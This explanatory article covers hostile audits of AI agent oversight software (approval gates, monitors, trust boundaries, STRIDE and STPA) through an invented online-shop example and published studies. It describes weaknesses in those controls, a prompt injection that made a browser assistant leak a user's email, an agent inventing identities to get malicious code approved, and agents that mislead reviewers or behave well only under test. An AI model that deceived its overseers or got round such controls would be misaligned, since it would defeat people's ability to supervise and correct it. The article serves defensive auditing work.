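# Hostile audits of AI oversight software

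## Oversight software, trust boundaries and hostile audits

An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Oversight software lets people permit, watch, record and stop an agent's actions. The operator is the person who uses this software to supervise the agent by setting rules, approving requests or overriding decisions. In a hostile audit of this arrangement, the auditor looks for assumptions about the operator and the agent that are built into the software, then tries to show that they are false and that harm follows.

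Hostile auditing goes back to the 1970s, when small teams tried to break into large shared computers, and much of its vocabulary dates from then.

### One request, start to finish

In an invented example, an online shop's payment service keeps timing out. An engineer, who is the operator here, asks an agent to find out why. The agent reads the service's records, concludes that the service stops waiting too early for the bank's reply, and asks to change one line in the service's configuration file to raise the time limit from 5 seconds to 20. A bad value in that file could stop every sale in the shop, so the change shouldn't go through on the agent's word alone.

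The software first checks the request against the permission rules, which list the actions the agent may take freely, those that need approval and those it may never take. Reading the service's records is allowed, deleting the customer database is forbidden, and writing to the configuration file needs approval, so the request goes to the approval gate, the component that holds an action until a person or program allows it. The gate shows the engineer the file, the old value, the new value and (usually) the agent's own explanation. She approves, and the software makes the change. In some set-ups an automated approver, often a language model, decides in her place.

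While the agent works, a monitor, often also a language model, reads its activity and flags what looks harmful, such as unexpected searches for stored card numbers. A log records the request, the decision and the result so that someone can reconstruct the episode later. A stop control lets the engineer end the run.

Commercial products have the same parts. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a manual page for the AI company's coding agent Claude Code, describes a tiered system in which the type of tool determines whether the agent needs approval. A request first passes through hooks, small programs that customers can add, and then through the rules. If the request is still undecided, the software can send it to a function in the customer's own application, which can put the question to a person. A hook can block a request, but according to Anthropic, a request that a hook allows is still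 subject to the rules that deny requests or require approval, and deny rules hold even in the mode that otherwise bypasses permissions. The program enforces all this, not the model. Anthropic says that written instructions shape what the agent tries but do not change what the program allows.

That division between what the agent tries and what the program allows is a trust boundary, a point where data or a request passes between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. The payment request crosses several trust boundaries as it goes from the agent to the rules, from the gate to the engineer's screen, from her click back to the gate, and from there to the payment service. At each crossing, the receiving side either checks what arrives or accepts it unchecked. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) warned that computers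 in a network accepted each other's messages as valid on the "questionable basis" that the machine at the other end was secure. A malicious user who controlled one machine might therefore compromise the whole network.

### What it means to trust too much

A trust assumption is something the software treats as true of an operator or agent without checking it. The payment gate relies on many of them. Some are about the engineer: that she is the one who clicked, that she read the change first, and that she would recognise a dangerous value. Others are about the agent, for example that its explanation describes the change it is requesting.

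Software trusts a party too much when it relies on a property that it does not check and harm follows if the property is absent. Every system has to assume something, so an unchecked assumption isn't a fault in itself. Suppose the agent attaches a ticket number to each request, and the software uses the number only to sort the log. A wrong number then wastes a few hours of someone's time. Now suppose the software also waives approval for any request whose ticket a manager signed off last week. The software still assumes that the agent gives the right number, but a wrong number now lets an unreviewed change into the payment service. Each finding in an audit report therefore records the consequence along with the false or unchecked assumption and the evidence for it.

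Auditors assume malice, even though the engineer may only be tired and the agent may only have misread the records. Anderson's panel explained why. The designers of commercial systems had considered only a benign environment, where any apparent violation was presumably an accident, so their controls contained accidents but failed against a malicious user who already had legitimate access. The panel also saw little chance of securing such systems by adding protection afterwards. An agent resembles that user in an important way, because it already has a valid account and the right to run programs.

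### The security ideas behind the audits

Anderson's panel proposed to build secure systems around a *reference monitor*. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The panel set three requirements:

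- nobody can tamper with the mechanism
- the system always invokes it
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely

For the payment service, this means that the agent cannot edit the permission rules, that no second route to the configuration file avoids the gate, and that the gate is simple enough for someone to verify that it works in every case. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would have broken the third, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. An automated approver built on a language model is even harder to verify,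 so it falls further short of the third requirement.

The reference monitor also has trust assumptions. Anderson noted that it presupposes positive identification of every user at all times, physical security and protected communications. So it offers little help with the operator's side of the problem. If someone else is sitting at the engineer's keyboard, even a perfect reference monitor will treat that person as the engineer.

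In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned experience of this kind into eight design principles. The one closest to the reference monitor is *complete mediation*: the system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering an earlier answer, because authority can change in the meantime. Present-day permission prompts offer this convenience, which Claude Code labels "Yes, don't ask again". If the engineer gives standing approval for configuration changes on Monday, and the shop freezes all changes on Thursday before a sale, the agent can go on making changes unless the freeze also cancels Monday's approval.

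*Least privilege* means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The agent needs to read some records and write one file, so it does not need the key that issues refunds. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that it also leaves fewer programs to examine when a question of misuse comes up, which helps auditors.

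*Separation of privilege* requires two keys instead of one, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what they protect. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the observation to Roger Needham and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box. The shop could require a second engineer's approval for payment changes. How much protection that adds depends on whether the two engineers judge the changes separately. If both read only the agent's summary, one misleading summary can deceive them both.

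The paper uses the word "prescript" for something very like an approval gate. A prescript is a rule that people must follow before access, and it makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. The paper's support for logs is more qualified. A record of a break-in is useful if nobody can tamper with it, but a clever intruder can often erase the traces. The paper presents all its principles as warnings and recommends a careful review of any design that violates one. Auditors can use the principles the same way, to decide where to look for flaws.

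The *confused deputy* is a problem with programs that act for someone else. Hardy illustrated it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the output overwrote the billing records.

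Every check in that story worked as designed. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own standing permission, and could not keep them apart. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Nobody could have seen this without checking every case in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler can write debugging output only where the user's own token permits.

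An AI agent is a deputy that can take instructions from many more sources. It works under the shop's credentials while it reads customer complaints, web pages and other people's code, any of which may contain text that looks like an instruction. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, predicts that AI agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". The parallel seems sound, although vendors have an interest in raising alarm. A gate that checks only whether the agent may write to the configuration file does not establish whose instructions the agent is following.

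### From tiger teams to the flaw hypothesis method

An auditor can use design principles to predict where flaws are likely, but still has to find them. By 1972, "tiger teams" were attacking computer systems to expose their weaknesses, and Anderson reported that no known team had yet failed. He still doubted the value of the exercise, because the results depended heavily on who was on the team, and repairing what a team found gave no assurance that it had found everything. If a team found nothing, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown.

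Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) were similarly critical in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, calling the existing techniques "quite primitive" because they consisted mostly of people reading source material by hand. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards wrote that it was generally acknowledged that an experienced programmer with detailed knowledge could break the security of most operating systems of the time. Its report left out many specifics to avoid increasing the number of people who could do so.

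The *flaw hypothesis method* brought some order to this. It came out of the System Development Corporation, which tested its clients' computers for weaknesses; Clark Weissman wrote it up in 1973 and Richard Linde in *Operating System Penetration* (1975). Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, describe its three stages:

1. **Hypothesise.** The team studies the system and proposes flaws that it might have, drawing on weaknesses in earlier systems, on unusual or prohibited commands, and on its own experience. A glossary entry, ATIS's *flaw hypothesis methodology*, adds a ranking: how likely the flaw is, how easy it would be to exploit, and how much control it would give.
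2. **Confirm.** The team thinks each suspected flaw through, checks the survivors against the code and documentation, and runs a live test only if it has to. Most tests never leave paper, according to Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*.
3. **Generalise.** The team asks whether a confirmed flaw is one case of a wider weakness. If it is, repairing the single case achieves little, and the whole family becomes a source of new hypotheses.

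Weissman includes a fourth stage, removing the flaw. *Computer and Information Security* (2025), a set of UC Davis course slides, still teaches the method but puts a "maybe" before that stage, since testers usually leave repairs to others.

The Michigan study illustrates these stages. Twelve graduate students spent a semester attacking the university's main computer system, which served about 25,000 accounts, with the computing centre's approval and full access to the code. Early on, they suspected that certain system routines checked information supplied by a user and then relied on it later, after it could have changed. A small test program confirmed this. They then generalised from the flaw and found essentially the same one in a number of other routines. The flaw was also far more serious than it had first looked, because there was "implicit trust" between the system's components, and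 a failure in the lowest layer of protection could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

The approval gate can have the same flaw. If an engineer approves a change at 10:00 and the software carries it out at 10:05, the change that runs may differ from the one she saw unless her approval is tied to that exact change. Approval binding is the guarantee that what runs is exactly what the operator approved. An auditor who finds it missing for configuration files would go on to check database changes, outgoing messages and anything else that waits in a queue.

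Hebbard and colleagues also noticed that weak spots often lay in the interfaces between components, more than inside the components, which is a good reason for auditors to start from trust boundaries. They agreed with Anderson that no team can show that it has found all of a system's flaws, or even a given fraction of them.

### Compliance audits and capability evaluations

Compliance audits and functional tests are easy to mistake for hostile audits. A compliance audit checks that controls exist, for example that the shop has an approval gate for payment changes and keeps logs for as long as its policy requires. Weissman distinguished functional testing, which demonstrates that a product's advertised controls behave correctly, from penetration testing, which looks for capabilities that appear in no specification and that the developers often don't know about. The payment gate could pass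 every functional test and still run a change that nobody approved, because no one thought to test for that.

A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as how well it writes code or how long a task it can finish unaided. The result helps estimate how much damage an agent could do and how likely it is to come across a gap in the controls by itself, but it reveals little about the controls. A hostile audit examines the software, the operator and the agent together, whether the system is a shop's payment gate or the monitoring that AI companies run over their own agents. Some of this work doesn't require a capable model, because a person can test what the gate lets through by typing in the agent's requests by hand.

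## Mapping the system and writing its trust assumptions as testable claims

Before anyone sends a false request to the payment gate, the auditors in a hostile audit map the system and list the assumptions each part relies on about the parts that send it input. They then restate each assumption as a claim that a test could refute.

### Drawing the map

Trail of Bits, a company that audits software for its makers, has published its own procedure for this work, called TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). TRAIL is a form of threat modelling, which means reviewing a system's design for ways someone could misuse it. Trail of Bits based it on Mozilla's quick procedure for assessing one component at a time. TRAIL covers the whole system, including each connection between components, because some weaknesses appear only when components interact.

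The auditors start by listing the system's components. For the online shop, these are the agent, the permission rules, the approval gate and its screen, the monitor, the log, the stop control and the payment service. The engineer, the administrator who edits the rules, and whoever receives the monitor's alerts also belong on the list, as does anything the agent reads, such as customer complaints. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues about Microsoft's method, warns against diagrams in which data goes into a store and nobody reads it. If the auditors can't name anyone who reads the shop's log, either they have missed a person or nobody is using the log to supervise the agent.

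The auditors then sort the list into trust zones. Trail of Bits puts a trust boundary wherever a security control stands between two components, or ought to, and groups the components that share the same boundaries. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), a guide to keeping the map up to date, gives a simple test: a component belongs in an existing zone if someone who gets into another component there would also get into this one. The shop ends up with five zones:

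- text from outside, such as complaints
- the agent
- the oversight server, which runs the rules, gate, monitor and log
- the engineer and her laptop
- the payment service

This test can contradict the official diagram. If the agent runs on the oversight server under the same account as the gate, anyone who controls the agent can alter the gate. The two then share a zone, even if the diagram shows a boundary between them. Such a gate would fail Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with a reference monitor.

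Next, the auditors draw every connection between zones, listing each data flow separately. Trail of Bits advises noting whether each connection is encrypted and what proof of identity or permission it needs. Connections within a zone matter less, but Hernan and colleagues would still list them. In their example, the designers' diagram shows a database on the same machine as the program that sends it data. If the database is actually on another machine, a connection that looked internal is as exposed as any other.

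### From assumption to claim

For each crossing, the auditors write down the receiving side's trust assumptions about the sender. Documents contain only some of these, so Trail of Bits also talks to its clients at length to uncover the unwritten ones. These often seem too obvious to mention, such as the assumption that the person who clicks "approve" is the person who signed in that morning.

"The engineer reviews each change" is too vague to test. A testable claim names the crossing, the party and a result that someone can observe, so that a single counterexample refutes it. Here are some for the shop:

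| Crossing | What the software takes for granted | Claim that a test could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to agent | Complaints contain information, not orders | No text in a complaint leads the agent to request an action unrelated to its task |
| Engineer to gate | The person who clicks is the engineer | The gate rejects an approval from any session in which she has not signed in |
| Gate to payment service | The change is still the one she approved | If the value changes after approval, the service refuses it |
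| Agent to log | The agent reports everything it does | Every change in the payment service has a matching log entry |
| Monitor to engineer | Someone sees the alert | A test alert at 3 a.m. gets an answer before the change takes effect |

Some assumptions are about a person's judgement, and testing the software alone cannot refute them. The auditors can still write a testable claim, such as that the engineers on duty, given twenty routine changes and one with a dangerous value, will reject the dangerous one. Testing this claim requires an exercise with real engineers and invented changes.

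In TRAIL, auditors also list the people or programs that could misuse each crossing. Trail of Bits calls each pairing of one connection with one actor a "threat actor path", and working through the pairs keeps the auditors from skipping an awkward one. From the pairs they write threat scenarios, each describing how someone could exploit a single crossing. A lightweight review ends with these scenarios and summary recommendations. In 2023 the company did a lightweight review of Pacman, the program that installs software on Arch Linux. In one scenario, someone could steal a key used to sign packages and sign a malicious version, which Pacman would install without warning that the signature had changed.

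A comprehensive review also investigates the scenarios and turns them into findings, each with a severity, an estimate of how hard it would be to exploit, and immediate and long-term remedies. Trail of Bits did this in 2022 for Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of a large online service. Linkerd's web dashboard had no access controls, so anyone who found its network address could study the system behind it. The designers had in effect assumed that anyone who reached the dashboard was entitled to be there.

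The map goes out of date as the software changes. *Continuous TRAIL* recommends maintaining at least the zones, the actors, the connections between zones and the security assumptions, and checking each new connection against the existing assumptions. Suppose the shop later lets engineers approve requests from a phone notification. The new connection may carry valid approvals from the right person and still break an old assumption, because the notification has room for only the first line of the change.

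### STRIDE and its view of people

STRIDE, an older method from Microsoft, gives auditors a fixed list of threats to look for. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has short definitions of all six, given here with examples from the payment service:

- **Spoofing** is a false claim of identity. Someone else approves a request from the engineer's account.
- **Tampering** is unauthorised modification of data, for example a new value in the request after she has approved it.
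- **Repudiation** means doing something and then denying it. The engineer says she never approved the change, and the log can't settle the matter.
- **Information disclosure** is a leak, such as card numbers copied into the monitor's alerts.
- **Denial of service** means crashing or overloading a system. A flood of requests makes the gate unusable.
- **Elevation of privilege** means gaining rights one shouldn't have, for instance if the agent becomes able to edit its own permission rules.

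Hernan and colleagues chart which threats apply to each part of a diagram. A running program is open to all six threats. Stored or moving data is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. People and outside systems are open only to spoofing and repudiation.

The fixed list helps people who aren't security experts. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) reports that many engineers found the usual advice to "think like an attacker" meaningless but were reluctant to admit it. He compares it to telling security experts to think like a professional chef. TRAIL takes more skill and time, and its results depend more on the interviewer, but the interviews can reveal assumptions that no list would have suggested. Auditors can also combine the two by drawing a TRAIL map and then checking every crossing for the six threats.

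STRIDE's weak spot for oversight software is that its chart lists few threats for people. An auditor who follows the chart will check whether someone could impersonate the engineer and whether she could deny an approval, but nothing in it prompts the auditor to check whether she read the change. Shostack acknowledged the general problem when he traced phishing to a failure to model people and said that how engineers should model them was an open problem.

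Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, get round this in *Secure human oversight of AI* by applying STRIDE to human oversight itself. Their diagram has five boundaries, and they count the right to intervene in a system as a privilege, alongside the usual rights to write data or run programs. They also draw the overseer as a process, which in Microsoft's chart is open to all six threats. For the shop, tampering with the engineer could then mean feeding her a misleading explanation, and denial of service could mean sending her more requests than she can read.

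*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) objects that STRIDE does not model the reasoning or emergent behaviour of AI agents well. That is true, but it matters less here. Hernan and colleagues recommend drawing whatever lies across a trust boundary as an outsider who may do anything, so an auditor can test whether the gate accepts a false explanation without predicting the agent's reasoning. The objection matters more where the control is an AI model's judgement, as with an automated approver.

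A more serious limit, which Hernan and colleagues concede, is that components that are safe individually may not be safe in combination, and that threats often appear only when people join systems together.

### Operator, software and agent as one control loop

Safety engineers in aviation and other industries have long dealt with accidents in which no component failed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats such accidents as failures of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses that feedback to form a picture of the process's state, which can be wrong or out of date.

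At the shop, the engineer controls the agent through rules, approvals and the stop control, and the agent controls the payment service through its changes. Alerts, logs and explanations flow back up to the engineer. An STPA analyst decides which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them, draws this loop, and then goes through every control action looking for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

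1. The controller does not act when action is necessary. The engineer sees an alert and leaves the agent running.
2. The controller acts when action does harm. She stops the agent halfway through a change and leaves the service half configured.
3. The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. She stops the agent after the change has reached customers.
4. The action ends too soon or lasts too long. An approval that she meant for one afternoon is still valid a month later.

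The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose the monitor correctly flags a bad change after ten minutes, the engineer presses "stop" at once, and the stop control works, but the change went live nine minutes earlier. Every crossing on the map passes its own test, and the shop still loses sales. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes losses like this, which occur even though every component works properly. It also singles out timing as a difficulty, because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them.

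STPA adds claims about the whole loop to the auditors' list. One for the shop would be that the time from a bad request to a completed stop is always shorter than the time a change takes to go live. Auditors can try to refute this claim by timing both.

### Three safety methods applied to a coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that a composite AI company uses internally. They examined what could still go wrong even if the company had a fair number of safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code before it joins the shared codebase, and human approval for commands outside a permitted list.

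Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for gaps in how an organisation says it will run a system. AI companies don't publish a single document of that kind, so they compiled one from safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards and laws. They found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. Four duties, including the authority to pause or restrict a model, had no named owner. In these documents, someone could approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody had the matching power to cut its use back. The documents also described controls such as command lists and sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) without identifying who writes the policies behind them. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they could miss a slow loosening of those policies.

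For the STPA part, the team drew a loop with three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineer and the agent. They highlight one unsafe action, a shutdown command that arrives after the agent has done the harm. The signal may have waited in a queue, or the staff's decision procedure may have delayed them after they recognised the danger. According to public sources, human review of flagged activity begins after around 30 minutes. The team used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, then condensed them into 35 types. Several of these translate directly into claims an auditor can test. One is that a permission stops working as soon as the engineer withdraws it, even if the agent still holds a credential issued earlier.

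The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with ordinary variation in how people and programs do their work. Carlucci and colleagues used it to find four ways in which sound controls could weaken without anything failing:

- Controls loosen together. Exceptions pile up and staff remove alerts that never fire, because the same pressures act on every safeguard at once.
- A new model arrives, and the monitor's settings still suit the old one.
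- Code and tests written by the agent gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and end up confirming what the agent said it intended. Careful reviewers do this too.

None of this shows that any real company has these problems. Carlucci and colleagues say that an owner missing from the public record may well exist inside the company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the team had only descriptions of how they are supposed to work. They did not rank the hazards, and they accept that other analysts could draw a different loop from the same documents. The results are best treated as hypotheses for someone with access to check. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the results may miss deliberate wrongdoing, which matters for a hostile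 audit.

### The cast the auditors assume

Hostile auditors have to drop that assumption, and they should say what they put in its place. Trail of Bits writes short profiles of the actors in a system early on, recording what access each has and how each might abuse it. For oversight software, the cast includes four versions of the operator:

- A hurried operator could judge the request correctly but doesn't look at it properly.
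- A mistaken operator looks and gets it wrong.
- An impersonated operator is absent, and someone else is using her account.
- A malicious operator has every right to be there and wants to do harm.

Ditz and colleagues rely on earlier research that gives four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs knowledge, self-control, suitable intentions and the power to intervene. The mistaken operator lacks knowledge, and the hurried one lacks self-control, as does someone who is exhausted or acting under threat. The malicious operator has the wrong intentions, and Ditz and colleagues raise the possibility of such a person being hired as the overseer. When an overseer lacks the power to intervene, the fault is in the software, as with a stop button that does nothing. Impersonation need not involve a failure of any of the four conditions, because the engineer may be well informed, alert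 and honest while someone else approves requests in her name.

The agent comes in three versions. A mistaken agent has misread the records and gives the wrong explanation without trying to deceive. A steered agent follows instructions in something it has read, which makes it a confused deputy. The third pursues an aim of its own and may choose its actions and explanations to avoid notice.

A mistaken agent, an agent steered by someone else and an agent with its own aim can all give the engineer the same false summary, so one test of the approval screen may cover all three. Other tests have to treat them differently. A mistaken agent's errors fall more or less anywhere, whereas someone steering an agent can target the one request that matters. An agent with its own aim might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Auditors also shouldn't assume it doesn't know how the controls work. Carlucci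 and colleagues cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that its internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards.

None of these characters has to be likely. Their purpose is to show which assumptions the shop is depending on.

### Three entries in the register

Suppose the auditors now test their claims on a copy of the shop's system, and three of them fail. Their register of findings then looks like this:

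| Finding | Claim that failed | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An operator can approve a request they raised | The gate refuses approval from the person who raised the request | An engineer raised a change and approved it; the log has her name in both places | One person can change the payment service with no second check |
| 2. The approval screen shows a summary written by the agent | The screen shows the exact change that will run | The auditors submitted a summary that did not match its change; the screen displayed only the summary | The engineer can approve a change she has never seen |
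| 3. An unanswered request is allowed after a timeout | Without an answer, the gate blocks the request | The auditors left a request alone, and it ran when the waiting period ended | A change can go live without anyone's approval |

The first finding matters because the shop's policy requires two people for payment changes. The gate records both names but never compares them, so one person can make and approve the same change. This removes the policy's intended protection against a malicious engineer. An honest mistake can do just as much damage, because the engineer who entered the wrong value can also be the one who checks it. An impostor needs only one stolen account instead of two.

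The second is easy to miss in a demonstration. The screen displays the old and new values for a one-line change, such as the new time limit, but displays the agent's summary for anything longer. The fourth pattern in Carlucci and colleagues' FRAM analysis suggests that an explanation can sway reviewers even when they can see the code. The shop's engineer doesn't see the code for longer changes, so reading more carefully won't help.

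In the third, the gate fails open, meaning that it allows an action when a check breaks or gets no answer. A gate that fails closed blocks the action instead, and Hernan and colleagues list failing closed among the basic principles of secure design. Someone at the shop probably chose the timeout so that work wouldn't stall overnight, but it lets an action through without approval whenever the engineer is too busy to answer or asleep.

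An auditor could have spotted all three by reading the gate's settings and the design of the screen. The tests add evidence that is hard to dispute, and they show where the documents are wrong.

### The audit of the Comet browser

Trail of Bits followed much the same route when Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the firm to test its Comet browser before launch. Comet's assistant can read web pages and operate the browser much as a person would. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, the auditors divided the system into two main trust zones: the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. They then traced how the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history carried data between the two.

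They used the map to decide where to test. In April 2025 they showed that text on a web page could lead the assistant to disclose a user's private email. The failed assumption was about material from outside both zones. The assistant could mistake a stranger's text for an instruction from the user or the system, and it had access to accounts the user was already signed in to.

Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the work. The central one is to keep system instructions, user input and outside content at separate levels of trust, with different checks for each. It also advises developers to map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment, give an agent only the permissions its job requires, validate and monitor an AI system's inputs as they would any other untrusted input, and test regularly with hostile text instead of relying on the model's training or on filters. Perplexity's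 security lead said the audit helped Perplexity find and close the gaps before launch. A client's endorsement on the auditor's own website isn't strong evidence that the fixes worked, but the case does show that a map helped auditors find a serious flaw.

### Structured and unstructured review

There is little evidence on whether a set procedure finds more defects than an open-ended search. Kwon (2026) tried to measure this in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, using language models to review five files of 100 to 219 lines from open-source agent projects. The files included a list of permitted commands, a component that passes dangerous commands to a person for approval, and a program that uses a language model to judge whether an action only reads data.

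The same model reviewed every file under two sets of instructions. The structured instructions told it to examine design, security, interfaces and maintainability in turn, and then challenge its own findings. The unstructured instructions just told it to find and grade all design and security defects. For comparison, a quality-assurance engineer had already read the files and recorded eight issues.

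The structured review reported 49 defects and the unstructured one 47. Some of these defects are unchecked assumptions of the kind an auditor looks for, such as code that treats permission for one session as permanent. The structured review fully matched two of the engineer's eight issues and the unstructured review fully matched none, which seemed to give the structured review a modest advantage.

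The structured review's apparent advantage did not last. Both reviews had run in one session, so the earlier one could have influenced the later one. When Kwon repeated them in separate sessions, the structured review found 45 defects and the unstructured one found 64. In a further test, the grader did not know which instructions had produced which review. Over three rounds, with 24 chances to match an issue, the structured reviews fully matched 6 and the unstructured ones 5. Kwon withdrew the earlier claim that structure produced better severity grades after blind graders lowered or rejected all of the most severe ratings. One supposedly severe defect was a list that became empty after an error, but an empty list approved nothing automatically, so the code failed closed.

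Kwon then ran a larger test of 184 reviews, following a plan fixed in advance. It used a smaller and a larger model and added eight files containing publicly disclosed security defects. When partial matches counted, the structured instructions did worse than a single sentence by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 14.6). When only full matches counted, the difference between the instructions was unclear, but the larger model beat the smaller one by 16.7 points. On this evidence, anyone using a language model for reviews has more reason to pay for a stronger model than to write longer instructions.

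The study is small, and Kwon acknowledges its limits. One person set the original answer key, and the researchers picked the files. The structured instructions were about 54 kilobytes long, so the larger test can't separate the effects of structure and length. It also provides little evidence about how well TRAIL or STRIDE works for human auditors. The models reviewed individual files, whereas a map of trust boundaries is mainly useful for finding flaws between components.

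## Where the software trusts the operator too much

The online shop's payment gate releases a change when an approval arrives from the engineer's session, the period between signing in and signing out. That approval protects the shop only if the person in the session is the engineer, has authority over the change, is paying attention, understands the request and means well. She must also be available when the request arrives, and the rules that decide which requests reach her must be right. The shop's software checks her identity once a day, at sign-in, and doesn't check the other six conditions.

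### Identity

A session proves only that someone signed in earlier, so the auditor asks what else a person needs to approve a payment change. One approval that reached the gate while the engineer was provably somewhere else would disprove the assumption that whoever uses the engineer's session is the engineer.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of work by the chip maker's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The most common failure it found was a lack of access control on the agent itself. Several agents held individual users' credentials but took instructions from any authorised user of the internal network. A colleague could therefore act with someone else's access, and the red team could often collect the credentials too. Linkerd's dashboard had a similar flaw.

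NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person instructing it. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder for the red team to test. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents the team tested or how many failed, so the findings are evidence that the flaw is common but don't show how common it is.

Agents can also pose as operators. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, an interview with Tony Garcia, security chief of the financial technology company Infineo, mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent in that test invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to get a person to approve malicious code. Garcia worries that people in a large organisation may approve requests from unfamiliar names without checking them. He adds that an employee could quietly delegate approvals to an agent.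 He expects organisations to need proof that a person is present, such as a thumbprint or a hardware key. This is one practitioner's opinion, but the auditors are testing for the same problems.

Fresh authentication removes the need to trust the session. Before a high-stakes action, the gate requires the engineer to prove again that she is there, perhaps by touching a hardware key, and the proof is valid only for that change. The shop should require this only for changes that could stop sales, because engineers who have to touch the key for every request will start doing that out of habit too.

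### Authority

An engineer may prove her identity and still have no right to approve a particular change. The auditor asks whether the gate checks her authority over that change or only her general authority to approve. An approval from someone who moved to another team last month would refute the assumption that anyone who can approve a change has the authority to do so. The first entry in the shop's register already refutes it, because an engineer approved a change she had raised herself.

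The fix is to attach approval rights to types of action and look them up at each approval, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires.

An operator can also have too little authority. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that organisations often make users responsible for an agent without giving them the means to supervise it. Such users risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. Passi and Singh want organisations to provide time, training and staff for oversight, and to specify who may:

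- halt an agent or revoke its credentials
- inspect its records or require it to redo the work
- escalate a concern, or contest a result before anyone relies on it

Auditors can test each of these responsibilities. For example, they can ask who may revoke the payment agent's credentials on a Sunday, then ask that person to do it. If nobody knows, or the named person lacks the necessary account, the shop has a responsibility on paper that nobody can carry out.

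### Attention

To test the operator's attention, auditors measure what share of harmful requests she stops at her normal pace, late in a long day. They can't rely on her own estimate, so they need to plant fake harmful requests that look real but do nothing if she approves them, and count how many she approves.

Research on the problem predates AI agents. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before people installed it. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

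People who supervise agents claim to be more careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

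Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully checked the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to scrutinise requests less, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so they are better evidence that inattention is common than of exactly how common it is.

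Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it in 143 sessions (13.6%). They blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

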